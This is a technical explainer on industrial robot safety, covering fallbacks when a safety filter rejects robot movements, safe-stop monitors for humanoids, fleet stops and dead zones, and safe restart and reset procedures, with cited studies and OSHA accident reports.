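Holding still is not always the most cautious response, because it can leave a machine beside a hazard. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared holding with three alternatives in simulation, as a robot arm carried an object past a battery module with two exposed terminals. A conductive object close to both terminals at once could short-circuit a charged cell. The scenario involved no people, and the study scored the electrical hazard by distance without simulating a current.

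OpenVLA, a learned model, turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate filter predicted where each movement would take the object over the next three control steps. If the object would come too close to the terminals, the filter rejected the movement and used a fallback.

- Holding cancels the movement, so the object stays where it is.
- Retreating moves the object in the direction that gains the most clearance.
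- Barrier projection calculates a small correction that keeps the movement close to the original command while preserving some of the clearance.
- Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command, and takes the first acceptable one.

The table gives the results for a filter that rejected movements towards both terminals at once, with 192 matched runs for each fallback. A run counts as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

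| Fallback | Runs that completed the task | Hazardous runs | Movements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreating | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rejection rules. Under all three rules, task success was 28 to 30 percentage points lower with holding than with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. In the table, seven runs were hazardous with holding and three with retreating, which is too small a difference to rank the two on safety. Judging by the rejection rates, holding may lower success because the object stays next to the terminals, the camera image hardly changes, and the learned model probably proposes much the same movement again.

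Many more runs were hazardous with the two least intrusive fallbacks than with retreating. Those two fallbacks change the command as little as possible, so the object keeps travelling along the edge of the forbidden region. Under a rule that kept the object away from either terminal, sampled search produced more hazardous runs (35.9%) than no filter.

The effect of holding on task completion varied with the task, however. With a second learned model, which carried a bowl, holding and retreating both completed 56.2% of runs under the either-terminal rule, compared with 59.4% without a filter. Retreating still had a lower share of hazardous runs, at 6.2% against 9.4% for holding. Retreating depends on accurate measurements. When Cao and colleagues gave the filter a wrong size for the object, typically off by 10 mm, hazardous runs under the same rule rose from 1.6% to 12.0%.

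These percentages don't apply to a cell with people in it. The danger at the battery came from the object's position, so moving it away always helped. A stationary arm near a person is usually harmless unless it is pressing on them, and an arm that backs away from one worker can swing its elbow into another. People also move, while the terminals were fixed. Retreating near people makes sense only if the robot can monitor the space behind it as well as in front.

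### Robots that fall without power

A humanoid robot needs power to balance, so cutting it makes the robot collapse, perhaps onto someone. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes the alternative researchers have tried, in which the robot first stands in a neutral posture with its arms at its sides, and staff can then attach a support harness and switch it off. Moving to this posture can also be dangerous if people surround the robot, the floor is slippery or uneven, or the robot is holding something.

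An ordinary robot arm stays in place without electricity or software once its brakes are on, but a humanoid can stand only while its motors, sensors and balance software are working. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that a humanoid must not brake too hard, because an abrupt protective stop can upset its balance beyond recovery and make it fall.

Gentler braking takes longer, so the separation formula requires more distance, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.8 m for every extra half second of stopping time. The formula also has no term for a fall. A robot 1.3 m tall that topples forwards can hit someone more than a metre from its feet, so a designer has to add this distance or show that the robot will not fall.

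#### The safe-stoppable envelope

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask from which states a humanoid can complete its stop. A state x here includes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and its balance at one moment. They assume a fixed fallback controller that tries to bring the robot to a stable stance, and define:

V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches the stance within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits, if the fallback starts in state x

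The safe-stoppable envelope is the set of states for which V(x) is at least a threshold α. If α is 0.95, it contains the states from which at least 95 stops in 100 would succeed. The envelope depends on the fallback controller, and a better controller would have a larger one.

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and testing it on a real robot would mean many falls, so Sun and colleagues estimate it in simulation.

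1. The robot performs its task while software records its state.
2. The simulator places a virtual robot in one of the recorded states and starts the fallback.
3. The state gets the label "stoppable" if the virtual robot reaches the stance without incident, and "unstoppable" otherwise.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state. Given enough examples, its output should approach the share of stops that succeed, which is V(x).

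Most states in step 2 are easy to classify and teach the network little. Sun and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which spends more of the simulations on difficult states, mostly near the boundary of the envelope. They start with three runs of the task and add three more in each round. After each round they find the largest prediction errors on a separate set of examples. In the new runs they then take states at short intervals where such errors are likely and at long intervals elsewhere. The resulting mixture is:

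p_mix(x) = (1 − β) × p_nom(x) + β × p_imp(x)

Here p_nom is the distribution of states in ordinary operation, p_imp is the distribution restricted to the difficult region, and β sets how much weight the difficult region gets. The p_nom share keeps the network from losing accuracy on ordinary states.

#### Results in simulation and on the Unitree G1

The test robot was a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. It picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. In the table, a missed state is an unstoppable state that the monitor classified as stoppable, and a false alarm is a stoppable state that it classified as unstoppable.

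| Runs and sampling | States labelled | Unstoppable states missed | False alarms among stoppable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, importance sampling, 54 runs | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real robot, importance sampling, 33 runs | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real robot, even sampling, 20 runs | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
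| Real robot, even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

In simulation, importance sampling missed slightly more unstoppable states than even sampling of 54 runs, but used 42% fewer labels. It also did better than even sampling with a similar number of labels, but some of that improvement may come from the greater variety of runs, because the importance-sampled data came from 54 runs and the evenly sampled data from only 30. A fairer comparison would thin out the 54 runs evenly until about 7,300 states remained.

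On the real G1, Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on only five new runs. It missed about one unstoppable state in 17 and raised a false alarm for three stoppable states in ten. The movements were real, but the researchers labelled the recorded states by replaying them in simulation, and an augmented-reality headset displayed virtual obstacles around the robot. Sun and colleagues give no count of physical stops that succeeded or failed. The trial therefore tests how well the monitor predicts simulated outcomes for real movements, but it doesn't establish whether the simulation correctly predicts real stops.

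About 35% of the evenly sampled states from the real robot were unstoppable, so an emergency stop at a random moment of this task would have failed about that often in the simulator. These states occurred mainly when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically the legs stood still but an arm hit something on its way to the neutral posture, because the fallback controller ignores the surroundings. A fallback that first withdrew the arms from the conveyor might make many of these states stoppable, and developing one would probably be more worthwhile than making the monitor more accurate.

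To trigger the fallback by itself, the monitor would also have to act while the robot is still inside the envelope, because below the threshold the fallback is by definition too likely to fail. Sun and colleagues ran only one simulated stop per state because randomly varying the physics hardly changed the outcome. This suggests V(x) drops steeply at the boundary, so a robot reaching for the conveyor could cross it with little warning. As future work, they propose a recovery controller that would steer the robot back into the envelope before stopping it. For now, the monitor alerts a human operator, according to the CMU Robotics Institute.

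More floor grip helps a truck stop sooner, but it can make it harder for a humanoid to stop without falling. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction in simulation, the share of unstoppable states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the share of those states that the monitor missed rose from 11.2% to 25.3%. They attribute this to the feet, which can no longer slip slightly during a hard stop, so the robot tips over their edges. Changing the joint damping and motor control settings made little difference. A walking robot's operating envelope therefore needs an upper limit for friction as well as a lower one, and a new rubber mat could take the robot outside it.

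#### Is the monitor reliable enough?

The threshold determines which error the monitor makes more often. In one simulated test, lowering it from 0.57 to 0.47 cut the share of unstoppable states the monitor missed from 18.5% to 0.6%, but raised false alarms from 1.1% to 38.0%. By the definition of the envelope, a lower threshold should make the monitor less cautious, not more, so these values probably refer to the predicted probability of failure. The large effect of such a small change is also surprising, because if most stops either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, a well-calibrated monitor would give few states a score near 0.5. An engineer should therefore choose the threshold from measured errors and not treat the score as a probability.

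Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unstoppable states satisfies SIL 2, a reliability level for safety functions that roughly corresponds to performance level d. Their evidence does not support this. The 99% is a share of simulated states, while SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour, including failures of the monitor's own hardware and software. If a robot entered one unstoppable state per eight-hour shift and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would miss one about every 1,300 hours, far more often than the once per million hours that either level allows.

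*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* similarly argues that a learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself supply the failure rates that certification requires. Makers also treat the balance software as proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or how it behaves after a fault. A better monitor would not fix this, because the robot would still need that software to stand.

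#### ISO 25785-1 and other planned standards

Existing standards leave a gap for these robots, which factories already use. According to BSI's notice of a proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability". These robots, which may have two legs, four legs or wheels, need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and ISO plans a Part 2 on integrating it into an application. A buyer will need both parts, because whether the G1 could stop safely depended largely on the conveyor in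 front of it.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid in a factory that is steered entirely by remote control, although that robot is just as likely to fall over when its power fails.

In December 2026, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on its plan to write mandatory national standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoid robots (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua, 2026). Manufacturers cannot yet design to these standards because they have not been written.

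### Fallback ladders

Any single fallback can fail, so engineers arrange several in order, in what is called a fallback ladder. A robot arm might first slow down, then make a controlled stop, then lose power. Each step needs a test for moving on to the next, such as "if the speed has not halved within 0.15 s, remove the power". Without a deadline, a faulty controller could keep attempting the controlled stop while the arm continues to move.

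A humanoid falls if its power is cut, so its last fallback has to be something else. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller, tested on a real Unitree G1, that takes over only once a fall is inevitable and moves the body to limit damage to the robot. A fall that spares the robot's most fragile parts may still injure a person underneath, so people still have to stay out of the area where the robot could land.

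A ladder can also help a robot resume work. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses one when a fixed set of safety rules has rejected every movement the robot's software proposed.

1. Stop: the robot brakes with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover: it reverses along its recent path to the last state in which the rules allowed some movement.
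3. Replan: the software proposes a larger number of shorter movements.
4. Escalate: the robot asks a person to take over by remote control and stores its sensor data for later analysis.

Zhong and colleagues say that the robot tries the next rung when one does not succeed, but they also assume that the first rung is always available. The ladder makes sense only if success means that the robot can resume its task, not just that it has stopped.

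The safety rules keep the first rung available by rejecting any movement after which the robot could no longer brake safely. This depends on a correct model of the robot, which an unexpected payload can invalidate. For the G1 at the conveyor, such a rule would have blocked many of the movements needed to pick up the object, since the simulated fallback failed from about a third of the recorded states. The developers would have had to improve the fallback before the robot could do the job.

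Decision speed also matters. Checking the rules takes 14 ms on the robot's own computer, while a full decision with the learned predictions typically takes 590 ms. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 3 cm in 14 ms and 1.2 m in 590 ms. Zhong and colleagues therefore let the learned model choose among permitted movements but keep it out of the decision to stop.

#### Why the frequency of each rung matters

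A robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence of a good design. Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes for each version of their system. The fixed rules cut the share of episodes with a collision from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck in 17% of episodes instead of 12% and completed barely more tasks. When learned ranking was added to the rules, the collision rate fell to 3%, the robot got stuck in 9% of episodes, task success rose from 55% to 62%, and the fallback rate fell from 11% to 8%.

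Zhong and colleagues call for reporting how often a robot reaches each rung, but they report only the overall fallback rate. Readers cannot infer the rate for each rung from the number of human interventions, because people also intervened in 21% of episodes with the original version, which had no ladder.

The missing detail can decide whether a site can afford the system. Suppose 40 robots each do 100 tasks a shift and 8% of the tasks need a fallback, or 320 fallbacks a shift. If the robot reverses for five seconds each time, the fleet loses about 27 minutes of robot time. If each fallback needs a person for five minutes, the site needs more than three people per shift to recover the robots, and they will be under pressure to clear alarms without looking into the causes.

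The counts are most useful when staff also record what triggered each fallback and the phase of the robot's task. If calls for help increase at one rack, someone may have moved a landmark or the floor may have become slippery. A rung that the robots reach only once a year needs its own tests, because daily operation provides almost no evidence that it works.

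## Stopping one vehicle, one area or the whole fleet

A truck can be inside its own operating envelope while the fleet is outside the fleet's envelope. For example, the truck's brakes, scanner and load may all be within limits in a zone with twice as many trucks as the engineers planned for. The fleet's envelope has at least four conditions of its own, and a single truck can check few of them.

- Traffic density has a limit, such as Negri's 40 robots in a zone. More trucks mean longer delays and less room to stop or turn back.
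- The network has to work, because orders and some stop commands travel by radio.
- The shared map has to be right. A wrong entry affects every truck that uses it.
- In robot-only areas, nobody may be inside. Robots there may have no sensor that detects people, as in the confined zones of ISO 3691-4.

### What the truck guarantees and what the fleet manager coordinates

A truck's scanner, safety controller and brakes work without the network. They stop the truck for a person in its protective field even if the fleet manager has just ordered it to drive on. The fleet manager assigns orders, calculates routes, resolves blockages and can temporarily close an area, but it is ordinary software communicating over an ordinary radio link. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), better known as VDA 5050, lets one fleet manager run trucks from several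 makers. The German car and machinery industry associations, which developed it, state that it should not be used as a safety standard.

The same division applies to maps. A robot plans its routes around any "forbidden zone" drawn on its map. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns customers not to rely on these zones to keep a robot away from a staircase or loading dock, because a position error or a blocked wheel can take the robot into a forbidden zone. MiR recommends bollards, or obstacles that can be detected by the laser scanners, which are the robot's only safety-rated sensors.

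A site that relies on the fleet manager to protect people has to build and assess the fleet manager as a safety function, as with the learned monitors described earlier.

### Stopping one vehicle

A truck stops when a person is in its protective field, when it has an internal fault or when someone presses its emergency stop. The other trucks keep running. If the fleet manager doesn't hold them back, they may drive right up to the person who has come to repair the stopped one.

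At 9:30 a.m. on 12 June 2021, an employee was working on an automated guided vehicle when a second one approached and struck his leg with its forks, according to OSHA accident summary 138450.015, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. A matching OSHA severe-injury report, number 2021064790, appears in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*. The report adds that the first vehicle had stalled at the plant in Grandview, Missouri, and that the worker was hospitalized with a fractured right tibia.

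Neither record shows why the second vehicle did not stop or whether anyone had closed the area to traffic. The first vehicle was stationary, which protected the worker only from that vehicle. A repair crew can protect itself without the network by placing barriers around the stalled truck, if the other trucks' scanners can detect the barriers and the barriers are far enough out to allow for the forks.

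Fleet software does not necessarily keep other robots away from a broken one. In the forum discussion *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*, a developer explains that Open RMF, an open-source fleet manager, does not do this by default because the best response depends on the situation. A site can get roughly this effect with mutex groups, which are parts of the map that only one robot may hold at a time. A robot taken out of service keeps its group, so the others stay out until someone releases the group by hand. This does not help when a robot stalls somewhere the installer has not already defined a group.

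Moving the broken truck by hand creates another risk. On 28 March 2019 in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, a worker was operating an automated guided vehicle manually when it swung round and hit another. The second vehicle struck the worker's leg, breaking it and pinning it between the two vehicles, according to an OSHA report reproduced by RecallCheck. A fleet manager cannot plan the path of a truck that a person is steering, so it should keep the other trucks well away.

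### Stopping the whole fleet

A central emergency stop, an open access door or the building's fire alarm can stop every vehicle at once. In an AutoStore system, robots run on top of a grid of stacked storage bins. *AutoStore Level 1 Troubleshooting*, from the supplier Kardex, tells staff to check for an open grid door if the system reports an error, and to reset the building's fire alarm before restarting.

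A fleet-wide stop can be slow. The emergency stop on the AutoStore service wall stops all movement within 20 seconds, according to Möller's *Preventive Maintenance Procedures for AutoStore R5 Robots*. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 m in that time, so the button offers little protection to someone already on the grid, and the door has to stay locked until the robots have stopped.

Stopping every truck at the same moment can also make them collide. Suppose two trucks follow each other at 2 m/s and receive the command together. The front truck brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the rear one, on a wet patch, at 1.0 m/s². The rear truck needs 0.67 m more to stop, so it hits the front one if the gap is smaller than that. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such secondary collisions occur.

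In a fire, a stopped fleet can block several exits at once, so MiR's *In case of fire* recommends including the robots in the site's contingency plan. Robot makers have tried two remedies.

- MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises a module that connects the fire alarm to the fleet manager, which then sends the robots out of predefined zones. This needs a working fleet manager and network at the moment of the fire.
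- Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes a button that stops all of the maker's robots in a zone. They finish handling the item they are working on, stop, and release their drive brakes so that people can push them aside. On a ramp, a robot with released brakes could roll away.

Magazino's "fire alarm" has no connection to the building's alarm or the fire brigade, which staff need to know before they press it.

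A fleet may also fail to stop. The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reported some firefighters as saying that robots on the grid kept moving while crews tried to put out a 2019 fire at an Ocado grocery warehouse in Andover, England.

### Closing one area with a dead zone

Most faults, such as a dropped box or a broken truck, affect a small part of the floor. Ogorelysheva and colleagues propose supplementing the emergency stop by closing only that part, which they call a dead zone. Their model divides the floor into square cells, and the fleet manager plans every robot's path in advance so that no two robots collide.

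1. The fleet manager announces a closed rectangle of cells. Any robot already inside has to stay there, because its condition may be unknown.
2. It checks the rest of every robot's planned path. Robots whose paths do not cross the rectangle carry on unchanged.
3. A robot that is too close to change course follows its old path into the rectangle and stops there. So does a robot whose detour would change its arrival time by more than a set limit.
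4. Every other affected robot drives to the ring of cells around the rectangle and follows it counterclockwise without stopping. It then rejoins its old path, earlier or later than planned.

In a simpler version, called basic handling, there are no detours. Every robot whose path crosses the rectangle drives in and stops.

Neither version is suitable for protecting a person inside the rectangle. If a fleet manager had used basic handling in Grandview to close the single cell where the worker stood, the next truck with a path through that cell would have stopped only after entering it. The version with detours sends fewer trucks in, but it still sends the closest ones. In both cases, the worker would have depended on the truck's own scanner.

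#### When the detours are free of collisions

For a rectangle of w by h cells, the ring has a length of:

P = 2(w + h) + 4

Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that no robots collide outside the rectangle if any two robots' planned positions are always at least this many cells apart:

d = 2P + 1

A robot on a detour is never more than P cells from where its original plan would have put it at that moment. If two robots both detour, the distance between them therefore shrinks by at most 2P cells, so they stay at least one cell apart. A separate timing argument rules out two neighbouring robots swapping cells.

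The proof has further conditions.

- There is only one rectangle, no larger than a maximum size fixed in advance, and its ring must be clear of the edge of the floor.
- All robots move at the same speed, one cell per time step, and never wait on the ring.
- Nobody replans a path during a detour, and no detour makes a robot more than P steps early or late.

Collisions inside the rectangle do not count. If two robots enter through the same cell, the method does nothing to prevent the second from hitting the first, which has already stopped there.

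#### What the spacing costs

The robots must always keep their distance, because nobody knows when a fault will occur. Even a one-cell rectangle has a ring of 8 cells and requires a spacing of 17.

Ogorelysheva and colleagues simulated a 50 by 50 grid for 1,000 time steps, with 30 random runs per setting. They announced the dead zone between steps 166 and 333. The table gives the average number of transport jobs completed with up to 15 robots, and includes two versions with less spacing than the proof requires.

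| Response | Spacing in cells (1×1 / 3×3 zone) | Jobs, 1×1 zone | Jobs, 3×3 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop of the fleet | No extra spacing | About 50 | About 50 |
| Basic handling | No extra spacing | About 210 | About 210 |
| Detours with proven spacing | 17 / 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Detours with about half that spacing | 9 / 17 | 120 | 75 |
| Detours with about a quarter of it | 4 / 8 | 160 | 125 |

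Basic handling lost one or two robots per event. Detours reduced this to at most one, the robot already inside the zone. But the proven spacing allowed only about 5 of the 15 robots on the floor at a time with the smallest zone, and 2 or 3 with the largest.

The emergency stop does badly partly because the simulated fleet never restarts. It completed about 50 jobs and lost about 175, so an undisturbed fleet would have completed roughly 225. The 74 jobs completed with proven spacing are a third of that. A site could therefore run its fleet at full density, stop all of it two thirds of the time, and still complete about as many jobs. A full stop of fewer than about 70 steps would lose no more jobs than basic handling does. The detours with proven spacing make sense only where losing a robot is very expensive, such as the remote sites Ogorelysheva and colleagues mention, where robots are scarce.

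With about half the proven spacing, no run had a collision. Each setting had only 30 runs, however, so at 95% confidence the true collision rate for any one setting could still be nearly 10%. With about a quarter of the proven spacing, 3% of runs with up to 25 robots had a collision, or one run in 30.

#### From the grid to a warehouse floor

Real trucks need time to respond, whereas in the simulation a robot one cell outside the rectangle can always turn away. The example truck from the section on protective fields needs 1.9 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a one-second network delay adds another 2 m. If cells were 1 m wide, any truck within about four cells of the rectangle would be too close to stop before entering it.

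VDA 5050 can make this distance much longer. The fleet manager releases a truck's route in stretches. Once it has released a stretch, it cannot change it and must assume that the truck has already driven it. The manager can try to cancel the whole order, but VDA 5050 treats cancellation as unreliable. So if a truck's released stretch runs through the new dead zone, the manager cannot rely on rerouting it, even if the truck is still 20 m away. Releasing shorter stretches would help, as long as new releases arrive before the trucks have to brake.

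Ogorelysheva and colleagues assume that a dead zone covers less than 1% of the floor, but even then the required spacing between trucks can be impractical. A 9 by 11 m zone covers just under 1% of a 100 by 100 m floor. With 1 m cells, the ring around it has 44 cells, so any two trucks would have to stay 89 cells apart. In a rack aisle there may be no ring, because the racks block the detour. Ogorelysheva and colleagues leave narrow corridors to future work.

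Damage to a small area can also have large effects. ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire* describes a 2021 fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, after three robots collided. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but about 800 workers had to leave the building and Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. A dead zone around the three robots would not have contained the smoke.

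The model does not include people. Ogorelysheva and colleagues list people and forklifts as an extension, along with several simultaneous dead zones and real truck movements. Until someone extends the model to people, a dead zone is a way to keep goods moving around a fault, and the site needs a separate safeguard if a person has to enter it.

### Letting people into a robot-only area

Amazon confines its Titan and Hercules robots, which navigate by reading barcodes on the floor, to areas that only authorised specialists may enter. When an item falls off a shelf or a robot breaks down there, someone has to go in.

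The simplest safeguard is to stop everything first. Pio's *How to enter and exit the grid* sets out the procedure for a robot storage grid, which only certified staff may use.

1. The worker presses "Stop" on the console and waits until the system has stopped and the light tower is steady yellow.
2. The worker clicks "Unlock door" and takes the key out of its lock. The door opens about ten seconds later, and only if someone has taken the key.
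3. The worker carries the key inside. Nobody can start the system until the key is back and the door is locked.

The key prevents a colleague at the console from restarting the robots by mistake, but it protects only the person who carries it. If someone else has followed through the open door, their safety depends on the key holder remembering that they are inside.

Stopping every robot disrupts more work as the fleet grows. *Robotic service device and handling method*, a patent text, describes a disadvantage of existing systems: every robot on a grid must halt so that one can be rescued. In many robotised warehouses, light curtains shut down large parts of the site or all of it when they detect a person, according to *Safe human-robot interaction in logistic applications for highly flexible warehouses* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

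Amazon workers used to mark out the zones where they would be working so that robots would avoid those areas. In 2019, Fox News reported that a wearable transmitter, which Amazon calls the robotics tech vest, had made this unnecessary. A worker activates an "access path" on the vest before walking onto the floor, and the robots slow down or change their routes. If they still get too close, they stop. At one Californian site, 25 to 30 people per shift wore a vest. Amazon's description gives no stopping distance or performance level, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the vest is a safety function or a traffic aid with a stop added.

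The EU research project SafeLog developed a similar vest that slows or stops only the robot near the wearer. Its developers worked with the certification body TÜV Nord from the beginning and say the vest costs much less than fitting every robot with a safety laser scanner. They also developed planning software for about 1,000 robots sharing a floor with people. According to CORDIS's *Novel technologies enable human robot interactions in warehouses*, tests in a near-real environment went well, but the developers had not yet tried the technology at a customer's site.

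Unlike a scanner, which detects anyone who enters its field, a vest protects only its wearer. Robots that rely on the vest's signal treat an aisle as empty even if it contains a visitor without a vest or a specialist whose vest battery has died. A site can reduce this risk by unlocking the door only while the system is receiving the vest's signal. If the signal disappears before the wearer has checked out, the robots in the area should stop.

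Robots that can detect people on their own would not need a robot-only area. Amazon's Proteus uses sensors to detect and avoid objects and already works outside the fenced areas. The current model is confined to loading docks at 25 US sites, but Amazon plans to deploy a new model across entire warehouse floors in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon launches worker robot that takes conversational instructions*.

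### When the network fails

Under VDA 5050, a truck that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the end of the last stretch that the fleet manager has released. At 2 m/s, a truck with 20 m left drives on for about ten seconds. This prevents a brief radio gap from stopping trucks in the middle of a junction, but the fleet manager cannot stop the truck during those ten seconds.

Magazino's robots stop by themselves after several minutes without a connection. That limits how long a robot can work unsupervised, but it is far too slow to protect someone who has just walked in. A disconnected vehicle will stop for that person only if it can detect people itself, as a truck with a working protective field can.

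A fleet manager can close an area with either of two kinds of VDA 5050 zone, and the choice determines how an outage affects the closure.

- A "blocked" zone is a ban. The fleet manager has to send each robot a new set of zones and then activate it. A robot that is offline never receives the ban and may drive in.
- A "release" zone needs permission. A robot has to ask before it enters, and without an answer it stays out. The permission can have an expiry time. If it runs out while the robot is inside, the robot stops, unless the site has configured it to continue or to leave the zone.

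Permission is the better choice where people may have to enter, because a broken link then keeps robots out. But not every truck supports every kind of zone, so a site with trucks of different makes has to check each model's data sheet. Cancelling a permission also takes time, and VDA requires the fleet manager to treat it as valid until the robot confirms the cancellation.

The lock on the door should follow the same rule. If the door unlocks as soon as someone sends the stop command, a worker may meet a robot that never received the command. The door should unlock only when every robot in the area has reported that it is stationary, or when a safety-rated switch has cut power to all of them. If one robot is offline, the door should stay locked until someone has located that robot from outside and made sure it cannot move.

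## Restarting after a stop

When a robot stops, somebody usually enters its workspace to clear a jam, pick up a dropped part or look for the fault. If the robot restarts while they are still there, they may have no time to react. The small ABB arm described at the beginning goes from rest to 1 m/s in 0.06 seconds, travelling about 3 cm.

Retsch writes in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety that most incidents with industrial robots happen outside normal automatic operation. People are usually in the danger zone when they set up a robot, test its program or look for a fault.

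### Three stages of recovery

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes after a stop, and reaching one does not guarantee the next.

- Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard.
- Task recovery restores the conditions that the task needs.
- Task resumption continues the work.

Suppose a robot arm drops a casting while carrying it to a machine. The arm is in a safe state once it has stopped and its power is off. Task recovery requires someone to remove the casting, find out why the gripper let go, and return the arm to a position from which its program can start. Resumption also requires that person to have left the cell.

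When a program restarts, it may reload its saved estimate of where every object is, even if people moved some of them during the stop. Gao and colleagues therefore require fresh observations before a robot reuses an old plan.

Learned controllers add their own hazard because many compute movements in batches. One model in the survey, π0, carries out 25 actions at 50 per second before it plans again. If an arm moving at 1 m/s stopped early in a batch and later resumed it, the arm could travel almost half a metre using camera images from before the stop. The controller should discard the remaining actions whenever the arm stops.

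### The procedure for a robot cell

A reset ends the stop and lets the controller accept a start command. In a fenced cell, returning to work takes four steps.

1. A worker clears the cause of the stop.
2. Everyone leaves the cell and closes the gate.
3. An operator checks that the cell is empty, from a place outside with a full view of it, and presses the reset button.
4. The operator gives a separate start command.

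ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sets conditions for the third step. The help pages of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, list several of them. The reset needs its own hand-operated device, works only if all safety functions and safeguards are in order, and must not cause any movement by itself. It takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot keep resetting the cell. The separate start command gives the operator a second chance to notice someone inside the cell.

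A safety standard quoted in Omron's *Let's Get Practical* requires an unobstructed view of the safeguarded space from the start and reset controls. The reset button must also be out of reach from inside the space, so that a worker can't reset the cell while standing in it. ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers the position of these controls relative to a person in the safeguarded space.

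In a large cell, machinery may hide part of the floor from anywhere the outer reset button could be placed. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes the usual remedy, a second reset button inside the cell. The worker presses it in the hidden area, walks out, and presses the outer button within a time limit. If the buttons are 8 m apart, the walk takes 5 seconds at 1.6 m/s, so a limit of 15 seconds leaves time to close the gate. A two-minute limit would give someone else time to walk in unnoticed. Even with a short limit, a worker could press the inner button without looking behind the machine.

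Sensors that monitor the whole floor would be a stronger check, but Fortress Safety, which sells safety equipment, considers them impractical or too expensive in some large or dusty areas.

#### Several people in the cell

One person can leave the cell and press the reset while a colleague is still inside. The switch maker IDEC warns that unintended resets of an emergency stop need special attention when several people enter a danger zone, and suggests a stop button that only a key can reset. Like the storage-grid key, this key protects only the person carrying it. A cell that several people enter therefore needs a key or padlock for each of them, and must not restart until all of them have removed or returned theirs.

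A stop and a key may not be enough to protect someone making repairs. Even with the electricity off, a raised axis can fall under its own weight, and a compressed spring can move a gripper. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard on unexpected start-up, covers this stored energy as well as the power supply. ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot* reports that, after the death at the car-parts supplier Ajin USA, OSHA cited the company for letting workers enter a robotic cell without shutting it down and securing stored energy.

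The current standard for robot cells treats these hazards separately. The contents list of BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, includes clauses on the restart interlock and reset, people trapped in the safeguarded space, unexpected start-up, and unexpected restart. A buyer can ask the integrator to show how the cell meets each one.

### What a closed gate proves

At 9:15 a.m. on 5 February 2019, a worker in the United States who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines. The OSHA account in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* contains no further details.

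The account does not show what set the arm in motion, so it is unclear whether a reset took place or, if one did, which condition the reset logic failed to check.

- Closing the door may have been enough to let the arm move. The missing condition would then be a deliberate reset from outside.
- Someone outside may have reset and started the machine. The missing condition would then be that the machine was empty.
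- The worker may have started a test from inside. The machine would then have needed a safe mode for that test.

In all three cases, a door switch would have reported a closed door correctly while the worker stood behind it.

In the second accident, on 23 June 2017, a worker entered a robotic cell to adjust the guide rails on which a gantry robot, one that travels along overhead beams, placed drive shafts. The robot cycled and pinned the worker against a conveyor, causing a puncture wound to the chest. The OSHA account in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* does not mention a gate, an interlock or a reset, so the failed condition is unknown here too. If the robot was waiting for the next part when the worker entered, there may have been no stop to reset, in which case better reset logic would not have helped.

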